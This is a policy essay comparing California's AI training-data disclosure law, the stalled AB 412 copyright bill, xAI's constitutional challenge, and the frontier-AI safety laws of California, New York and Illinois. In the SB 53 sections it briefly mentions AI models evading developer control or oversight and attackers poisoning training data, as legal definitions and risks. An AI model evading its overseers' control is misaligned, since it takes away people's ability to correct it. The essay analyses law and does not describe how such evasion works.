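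When Goodwin reviewed the first disclosures in January 2026, neither the statute nor any official guidance specified how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. OpenAI covers all its California systems on one short page. It posted a separate document for the EU, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about a single model.

### Looking for one book

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The novelist's problem is an example, because AB 2013 requires only a written description of the training data, while the novelist needs "membership access", a yes or no answer about whether one book is in it. Shen and colleagues knew of no policy that required such access.

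The summaries don't rule out that the novelist's book was used for training. The novelist could ask the chatbot to recite the first chapter, but a model can retain a text without reproducing it on request, so failure wouldn't show that the book was left out. Success would not be conclusive either, because researchers have found that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them. The remaining option is a copyright suit, which few novelists can afford. In such a suit, a court may order the company to open its data for inspection, as one did in a case against OpenAI.

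Membership access would be cheaper for the novelist, but a company that searched only for exact strings of words could miss a translation or a lightly altered copy and truthfully report no match. Only someone with access to the data could check the company's answer.

Confirmation that a novel is in the training data might also be of limited use to its author, because it doesn't show where the developer got the copy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) summarizes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled, and authors in the affected group were expected to receive around $3,000 each. Much therefore depended on where Anthropic got its copies.

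The "enforcement gap", as Shen and colleagues call it, concerns whether companies disclose what the law requires, and do so truthfully. AB 2013 has no standard form, which makes the summaries hard to monitor. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, since a frank account of copyrighted sources could invite a lawsuit worth far more than the $2,500 penalty. The low penalty and the risk of a lawsuit largely explain the word "may".

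The third problem, the "impact gap", is that even accurate, well-enforced disclosures might not change what companies do. Shen and colleagues give an example from food labels. When American rules began to require the disclosure of sesame, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. The phrase "may include copyrighted material" similarly protects the company while giving the reader almost no information. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Johnston's article does this kind of work, although the summaries contained little to interpret.

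Wider access to training data can reveal much more than a summary does. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a Stanford Internet Observatory study that identified 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a commonly used set of training images. A developer could have honestly answered all twelve of AB 2013's questions about LAION-5B without revealing those entries.

### Whether a list of contents is enough

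Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much. A list of contents shows what a company included but not why, and people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run crawlers that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which ones they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterward tends to make a messy series of improvised decisions look orderly and inevitable.

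The argument is strongest for bias. A speaker of a minority dialect gains little from a list of a billion web pages, and would learn more from a page explaining how the company decided which sites to visit and which text to filter out. The argument is weaker for copyright, because the novelist can object without knowing why a company took the book, and would be satisfied with a searchable list.

### AB 412, the bill that would have answered the novelist

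Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025 to give copyright owners a way to ask. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), as amended on June 30, the process would work as follows:

- The owner of a work registered with the US Copyright Office sends the developer proof of identity and the registration number, through a form on the developer's website.
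- The developer searches its training datasets and other relevant records for exact or "substantially similar" copies, using methods that can cope with changes such as cropping or a different file format.
- Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of that owner's works it found.
- If the developer doesn't respond, the owner can give notice and, after a further 30 days, sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Each day of delay counts as a violation.

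The bill exempts models trained only on freely available public datasets or on material licensed for AI training, along with noncommercial university and government research. An owner could normally send a developer only one request per quarter about the same model, though each request could cover many works. The developer would answer the owner privately, so the disclosure would reach fewer people than one under AB 2013, but it would be much more useful to the owner.

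Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill. They mainly argued that artists cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Concept Art Association added that developers could use the system to reassure artists or to negotiate a license. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that to win a copyright case, artists generally have to show that the other side had access to their work, which is hard for little-known artists because few people have seen their work. According to CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan told a hearing that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained."

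The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, opposed AB 412. In a letter to the Senate, EFF (2026) said the bill "demands the impossible" because nobody can run mass automated searches of the Copyright Office's records. Photographs and newsletters may be registered in groups, with little information about each item, and a forum user can post an original poem without indicating who owns it. *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) adds that software companies can register code without making it public. EFF also expected that large companies would hire compliance teams and small developers would give up.

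EFF was writing about the May 28 version, and its main objection is weaker against the June 30 text. Under the later text, a developer would only have to search after an owner came forward with a registration number, so it would not have to work out who owns every forum post. That looks feasible for a published novel. For an unpublished program or one photograph in a group registration, the number may not be enough to identify the work. The developer could ask for other information it reasonably needed, such as a description, but could not insist on a copy in a form suitable for training. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for books, but EFF's objection is reasonable for images and code.

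EFF also argued that federal copyright law might override the bill. It said copyright owners faced no significant barriers to suing without the bill, since they and others had already filed more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies. The Judiciary Committee thought the bill would probably survive the Copyright Act's express ban on state laws that create equivalent rights, because it gave owners information but no control over training. The committee was less sure whether a court would find another conflict with federal law.

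Industry groups raised many of the same problems, along with the risk to proprietary information. They also said AB 412 was unnecessary because California already had AB 2013, although industry pressure had reduced that law's requirement to a high-level summary. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the data, and pointed to the company's deals with news organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

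The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, which held it on August 13, 2026, the last action recorded in CalMatters' *AB 412*. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

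## xAI's lawsuit against the training-data law

On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing it. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case in November. The suit concerns a short summary of training data, but groups that work on catastrophic risk have taken California's side because they fear a win for xAI would also endanger laws on dangerous capabilities.

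### The case so far

xAI made three claims under the US Constitution: that California was taking its trade secrets without payment, that the state was forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI posted a summary of its own, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI said this summary revealed no secrets, but argued that full compliance would require more.

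In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement against it while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. xAI won only on standing, the right to bring the case. California had argued that xAI lacked standing, but would not rule out enforcing the law against the company.

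xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The court heard argument on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Judge Bernal has paused the case in the meantime, and companies still have to publish their summaries. The appeals court is deciding only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but its choice of legal test would guide later cases.

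### Taking trade secrets without payment

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. To win on this ground, xAI has to show that it holds trade secrets in its datasets, that AB 2013 would force it to reveal them, and that revealing them amounts to a taking.

The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a taking depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. xAI makes two versions of its takings claim. The bolder version is that publication destroys a secret completely, so California must pay compensation however good its reasons. Under the other, a court would weigh the company's financial loss and expectations against the law's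 purpose. The argument about expectations has some force for older models, because AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022 and the governor signed it only in September 2024. It is much weaker for models that xAI built after that.

To show that its datasets are secret, xAI says that it binds employees to confidentiality and limits who can open the datasets and for how long. It also points to court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that let only the lawyers see training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports California, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That objection misses part of the claim, because a company's choice of sources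 can be a valuable secret even if it owns none of them.

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified any. xAI conceded that AI companies' datasets often overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Companies can often file such details under seal, so xAI might have been able to give specifics without making them public.

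The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's case. If the attorney general accepts them as sufficient, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would probably have to show why a similar page would expose its secrets when its competitors' pages exposed none of theirs. The vagueness that made the summaries useless to the novelist therefore protects the law against this claim. If California required developers to name each source, the novelist would learn more, but xAI would have a stronger case.

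### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply stricter or looser tests depending on the kind of speech, and the parties disagree about which test applies to AB 2013.

| Test | Speech it covers | What California would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the government dictates | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it |
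| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, as an advertisement does, and a page about datasets proposes nothing. Judge Bernal followed a broader Ninth Circuit reading from *Stolfi* (2025), a case about reports that drug manufacturers must file with a state agency. On that reading, speech can also be commercial if it informs people about a purchase they are making or might make. California's attorney general took the same line on appeal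 and called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

xAI also argued that the law targets viewpoints, because its supporters hoped to expose biased data. The judge replied that the phrase xAI quoted about "implicit and explicit biases" came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the statute. That reply doesn't dispose of the argument, since xAI also cited legislative history about helping to "identify and mitigate biases", according to the National Law Review. A better answer, which the judge also gave, is that nothing in the text suggests California is trying to influence what Grok says. None of the twelve items asks about bias.

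Judge Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech and chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. In the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and not unduly burdensome. But he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising.

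Under *Central Hudson*, much depends on whether the summaries are useful. The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything from them, and gave the example of someone checking whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he also said that xAI might later prove that the summaries are of limited use, or that California had demanded more than it needed. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win.

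The choice of test could therefore decide the case. Under strict scrutiny California would probably lose, because helping people compare chatbots is a worthwhile aim but hardly a compelling one. Under *Zauderer* it would probably win, because the required facts are mundane and OpenAI tried to meet the duty with one short page. The middle test is the hardest to predict. xAI could argue that consumers learn little from a page like OpenAI's, so the vagueness that helps California against the takings claim would hurt it here.

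### Whether rivals gain more than customers

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its data. Competitors have the skill and motive to use those details. Developers spend heavily on finding good data that their rivals lack, and a rival that learns of a source can try to get the same material. According to Popular AI, xAI added in its reply brief on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off other companies.

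I would be a mistake to dismiss this.

AB 2013 requires the summary to include "the sources or owners of the datasets". Supporters of the law compare the summary to an ingredient label, but food labels don't usually name suppliers. A company that had found an obscure archive would lose some of its advantage over competitors by naming it, and most people who ask Grok for a recipe wouldn't care which archive it was.

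The argument is weaker for business customers. A hospital can test how well a chatbot answers medical questions, but those tests won't show whether the developer had permission to use its data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, pointed out to the appeals court that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered some customers protection against intellectual-property claims. Companies would have little reason to offer this protection if customers never worried about such claims. The argument is also weak against the law's "whether" questions. A rival gains nothing from learning that xAI used some copyrighted material, because it will already have assumed so.

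### The vagueness claim

Due process requires that a law give people fair notice of what they must do. xAI argued that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of twelve items is open-ended, so a developer can't know what else to include. Judge Bernal noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He thought the incomplete list was probably clear enough, because the Ninth Circuit has accepted laws that list no factors at all.

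The statute refers in some places to data used in "training" and in others to data used in "development", and the judge put off deciding how they differ until he had more evidence. He also left open whether a developer must describe systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it has any. He treated the challenge as limited to xAI's circumstances, although the company's motion had also called the law unconstitutional on its face.

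The open-ended list may cause California more trouble on appeal. Popular AI reports that at the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The term "high-level" limits how much detail a developer must give but not how many topics it must cover. The lack of a limit on topics also matters for the speech claim, because it makes the law's burden hard for a court to judge.

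### Why an AI safety group defends a training-data law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which works on legal rules for AI that balance innovation with security and public safety, filed a brief supporting California on July 22, 2026. Eighteen other organizations and ten individuals joined the brief. They include groups focused on the risks of advanced AI, such as the Secure AI Project and Encode, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes about AI's long-term impact. EPIC, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project also signed. No groups focused on advanced AI risks were among the bill's listed supporters in June 2024, so the lawsuit has brought the law new allies.

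The signatories argued almost entirely from present harms. They wrote about artists who want payment, parents who worry about the data used to train a chatbot, and financial advisers with duties to clients. They said California had substantial interests in consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy. They also answered xAI's point about bias with technical examples, such as a traffic model that fails at weekends because its developer trained it only on weekday commutes.

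The signatories asked the court to apply *Zauderer* rather than *Central Hudson*. Their position seems stronger than Judge Bernal's, at least within the Ninth Circuit, which held in *CTIA* (2019) that *Zauderer* can apply to commercial disclosures even when the government isn't trying to prevent deception. The Supreme Court could still take a narrower view. A request to put *Stolfi* on hold was pending there in July, and the signatories argued that *CTIA* and another 2019 decision would support California even without *Stolfi*.

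Some of their factual claims are less convincing. They said developers already publish this kind of information in model cards, but OpenAI, for one, disclosed almost nothing about its data in the 2025 index. They also suggested that the summaries would help the public find out whether a model was trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. That could work if a developer named LAION-5B, since readers could look up what researchers found in it, but not if the developer wrote "public internet data".

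A day later, two of the group's lawyers explained their wider concern in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). They called a First Amendment win for xAI a "roadmap" for challenging every state AI transparency law, and named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which concern catastrophic risks from advanced models.

Other supporters of the law included AI researchers and the Knight Institute, which works on free speech. The researchers told the court that hidden training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", where test questions end up in the training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute argued for a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

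### How far a win for xAI would reach

The "roadmap" argument depends on which claim wins, and on how broadly the judges write:

- A takings win would do limited damage elsewhere. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve.
- A vagueness win would rest on AB 2013's own wording, so it would probably not carry over to a law with different terms.
- A narrow speech win might hold only that these summaries do too little for consumers. Other states could then defend their laws on grounds of public safety.
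- A broad speech win would be the dangerous one. If the court limited commercial speech to proposals for a transaction, laws on catastrophic risk could face strict scrutiny too.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* likewise treats the speech claim as the main threat. Some transparency laws could survive even strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a far stronger interest than helping people choose a chatbot. But California would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work, and companies would have good reason to sue.

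A win for California might also protect these laws less than the safety group hopes. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a rule about commercial speech because it informs people deciding whether to use a model. A report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon matters mostly to people who may never use the model. Businesses might want to read the report before buying, but it is less closely tied to a purchase. SB 53 would benefit more from a ruling that applied *Zauderer* broadly than from one limited to information that helps consumers choose.

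Ben Rashkovich, one of the group's lawyers, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, told Transformer that they expected California to win. MacKenzie compared the case to an existential risk, unlikely but with huge consequences. The district court's "distinct possibility" and Judge Forrest's question suggest that the risk of California losing is not tiny. Simpson (2026) observes in *xAI v. Bonta* that the stakes are higher because there is less political will for other kinds of AI regulation. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026.

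### Facts about data and judgments about risk

A safety framework states a company's own judgments about risk, which probably makes it harder to defend in court than a summary of data.

On November 9, 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws that differ in a similar way. One requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies to publish their financial risks from climate change and their efforts to reduce them, according to Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025). The court declined to block reporting of a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, but held that requiring the risk reports probably violates the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures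 in Place* (2026).

A data summary looks like the emissions report, since both describe what a company used or did, and a safety framework looks like the risk report. The match is imperfect because the court also ruled against reporting of indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers. Those are also figures, so the distinction can't simply be between numbers and opinions.

An earlier case supports the same distinction. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. The judges thought that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but the required reports would reveal its opinions on contested subjects. xAI relies on this case and objects in particular to having to explain how its datasets serve a system's purpose and why it cleaned them. Legal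 Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that the reasons developers clean data are not controversial. That is true of the reasons for deleting duplicates, but less so of the reasons for filtering out text that somebody considers hateful. Even so, a statement of how much weapons risk a developer will tolerate is far more contestable.

Framework requirements have some advantages in court. The state's interest is stronger, and several leading developers published frameworks before any law required them to. Requiring a company to publish a policy it already has resembles the part of *X Corp.* that favored disclosure. Capability disclosure also includes plain facts, such as how many test questions a model answered correctly or how long outside testers had with it. Legislators could require companies to disclose those facts and be more cautious about demanding their conclusions.

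They could also ask developers to report the conclusions confidentially to a regulator. On appeal, xAI tried to distinguish *Stolfi* by stressing that the drug manufacturers reported to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. If that distinction matters, a requirement to disclose only to a regulator would be easier to defend in court. Frontier-risk advocates could accept such confidentiality for many test results, but it would do little for the novelist.

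## California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and its counterparts in New York and Illinois

In June 2025 a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that AI developers tell the public more about where they get their data and how they test and secure their models. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but has no requirement about data. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies of SB 53, also without a data requirement.

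### The California Report's list beside SB 53's

Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047. The report took no position on any bill, but State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used the report to expand another bill, SB 53. That bill originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added disclosure duties in July 2025, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

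The table sets the report's five areas beside the enacted text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Area | Disclosure the report recommended | Disclosure SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | How developers obtain data, for example by crawling the web, buying licenses or paying people | None |
| Safety practices | Risks, safeguards and how the two relate | A published framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model |
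| Security practices | How developers protect unreleased weights | A description in the framework |
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests by the developer and by outsiders, including the outsiders' time, access, pay and freedom to publish | Summaries of results, and the extent to which outsiders took part |
| Downstream impact | How people use models across the economy | Intended uses and restrictions; severe incidents go to the state in confidence |

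Bommasani and colleagues gave four reasons for openness about data: exclusive licenses can shut out competitors, datasets can contain child sexual abuse material, attackers can poison them, and the owners of the works in them may not have consented. Poisoning, at least, should worry frontier-risk advocates as much as anyone. Their report mentioned AB 2013, California's training-data law, but still called for "more dedicated visibility into data acquisition".

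### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that has to post a data summary under AB 2013 will usually have no duties under SB 53.

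Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models currently qualify, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

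- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

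Almost everything on the harm-focused list falls outside this definition. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants causes no deaths, and its harm is spread over many decisions. Downloading pirated books to train a model might count as theft, but the company downloads them, not the model.

### The framework, the release report and the confidential summaries

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, how it uses test results to decide whether to release a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight.

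The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but it doesn't set any thresholds or require any particular safeguard, so a framework that promises little is easy to follow. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which would at least give critics a dated document to cite.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

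Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish yearly totals without naming companies.

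Developers may redact what they must from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't require them to send the full text to anyone, so a regulator who suspects an excessive redaction would presumably have to go to court to check.

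Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum for AB 2013. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

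### What frontier-risk advocates gave up

SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. Developers would have needed safety protocols before they started training, and a new state board would have overseen them. SB 53 replaced most of this with duties to publish information, some of which narrowed during the summer of 2025. Two papers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), record the changes. One was written for a July hearing and the other for a September hearing.

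| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Developer explains why it released the model | Framework describes how the developer decides |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer discloses whether it can | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | No requirement |
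| Outside testing | Covered by the audits | Testers' time, access, independence and limits on what they could disclose | Extent of outside involvement |
| Risks from internal use | Safety protocols before training | Public assessments | Confidential summaries |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million |

The ban was the biggest loss, because SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. Cutting the information on outside testing was a smaller loss but is harder to defend, because the California Report had specifically recommended disclosing those details and they are safe to publish.

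The September amendments also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the enacted law includes it only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and no one was hurt, the company would have no duty under this provision to tell California. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because the purpose of reporting a theft is to let officials act before anyone is hurt.

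Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection, which the committee noted excludes hired red-teamers and auditors. One change instead broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Newsom's veto message faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. SB 53 still selects models by size and adds a revenue threshold, although the California Report cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Wiener won Newsom's support mostly by requiring less of the same companies.

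### What companies accepted and what they fought

Anthropic supported SB 53. In the letter that the committee quotes, the company said the bill would formalize practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It also warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. That warning is a good argument for making voluntary commitments mandatory. But the letter also shows that the bill required little new work from a company that already published a framework and system cards. Anthropic would have had to do more to meet a serious requirement to disclose training data, given how little it disclosed about data in the 2025 transparency index.

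No other frontier developer is on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents under its own name. Trade groups spoke for the industry. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three others opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Their joint letter accepted the broad idea of frameworks and release reports, and thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required, but it raised several objections:

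- The revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models. The groups gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.
- A developer shouldn't be responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.
- Quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services were too frequent, and hackers or foreign adversaries might steal them.
- Developers shouldn't have to justify redactions. The law should simply not require confidential information in the first place.
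- California's existing whistleblower law was sufficient.
- A $1 million fine was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and companies should get at least 60 days to fix a violation.

The first objection has some merit, and the California Report supports it. The groups raising it are also asking for a wider law than the one Wiener proposed, which is unusual because they represent the companies already covered. The worry about stolen summaries is also reasonable, but it is a reason for the office to guard them carefully, and SB 53 already limits access to staff who need to know. The remaining objections mostly concern cost and legal exposure, and the enacted text reflects none of them.

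### Why SB 53 has no training-data item

The drafts of SB 53 don't show that anyone traded data disclosure away to get the safety provisions through. The July analysis, which describes the bill before the main round of narrowing, lists no data item. The September analysis lists about a dozen concessions to opponents, and none concerns data. Wiener did have reason to expect a fight over data, because TechNet and Chamber of Progress had both pressed for changes to AB 2013 the year before. But if he gave up a data item, he did so in private before the July text, and it didn't stop either group from opposing SB 53.

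The trade groups' letter is weak evidence here. It quotes the California Report several times to argue against the bill and never mentions data, but the groups had no reason to draw attention to a recommendation their members would dislike.

Alternatively, legislators may have thought AB 2013 had already dealt with the subject. The official digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes AB 2013 as existing law before it explains what SB 53 would add. SB 53 also states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws, so a frontier developer in California has to comply with both SB 53 and AB 2013. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more openness about data, but they also advised legislators to harmonize new rules with existing ones and avoid duplicate burdens.

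The digest is weak evidence of motive, because digests routinely describe related law, but the timing is more persuasive. When Wiener rewrote SB 53, AB 2013 had not yet taken effect, so nobody had seen how vague the companies' summaries would be. Waiting to see how the new law worked would have been sensible. Anyone who wanted stronger data disclosure could also work on AB 412, the copyright owners' bill. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that wrote both analyses of SB 53.

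I think SB 53 has no training-data requirement mainly because it inherited its subject, catastrophic risk, from SB 1047. The September analysis mentions bias, privacy violations and copyright infringement among the AI risks that have already caused real-world harm, but the bill's duties are tied to its definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener's statement to the committee lists five things the bill would do, none of them about data. Two of the three sponsors named in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work on the risks of advanced AI. The third was Economic Security California Action. Given that subject and those sponsors, someone would have had to push for a data requirement, and the record doesn't show that anyone did.

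Harm-focused groups supported SB 53 despite the omission. Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition and the state's labor federation, which had all supported AB 2013, are on the list of SB 53's supporters. The list also includes the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Common Sense Media and the service workers' union SEIU California, alongside frontier-risk groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. It doesn't show how much each group cared, and some may have signed on before the September amendments. Still, their shared support suggests that the two camps didn't see their demands as rivals.

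### The copies in New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one core template. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

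| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audits on January 1, 2028 |
| Computing and revenue thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same | Same |
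| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Release report | Summaries of assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Confidential summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
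| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Training-data disclosure | None | None | None |

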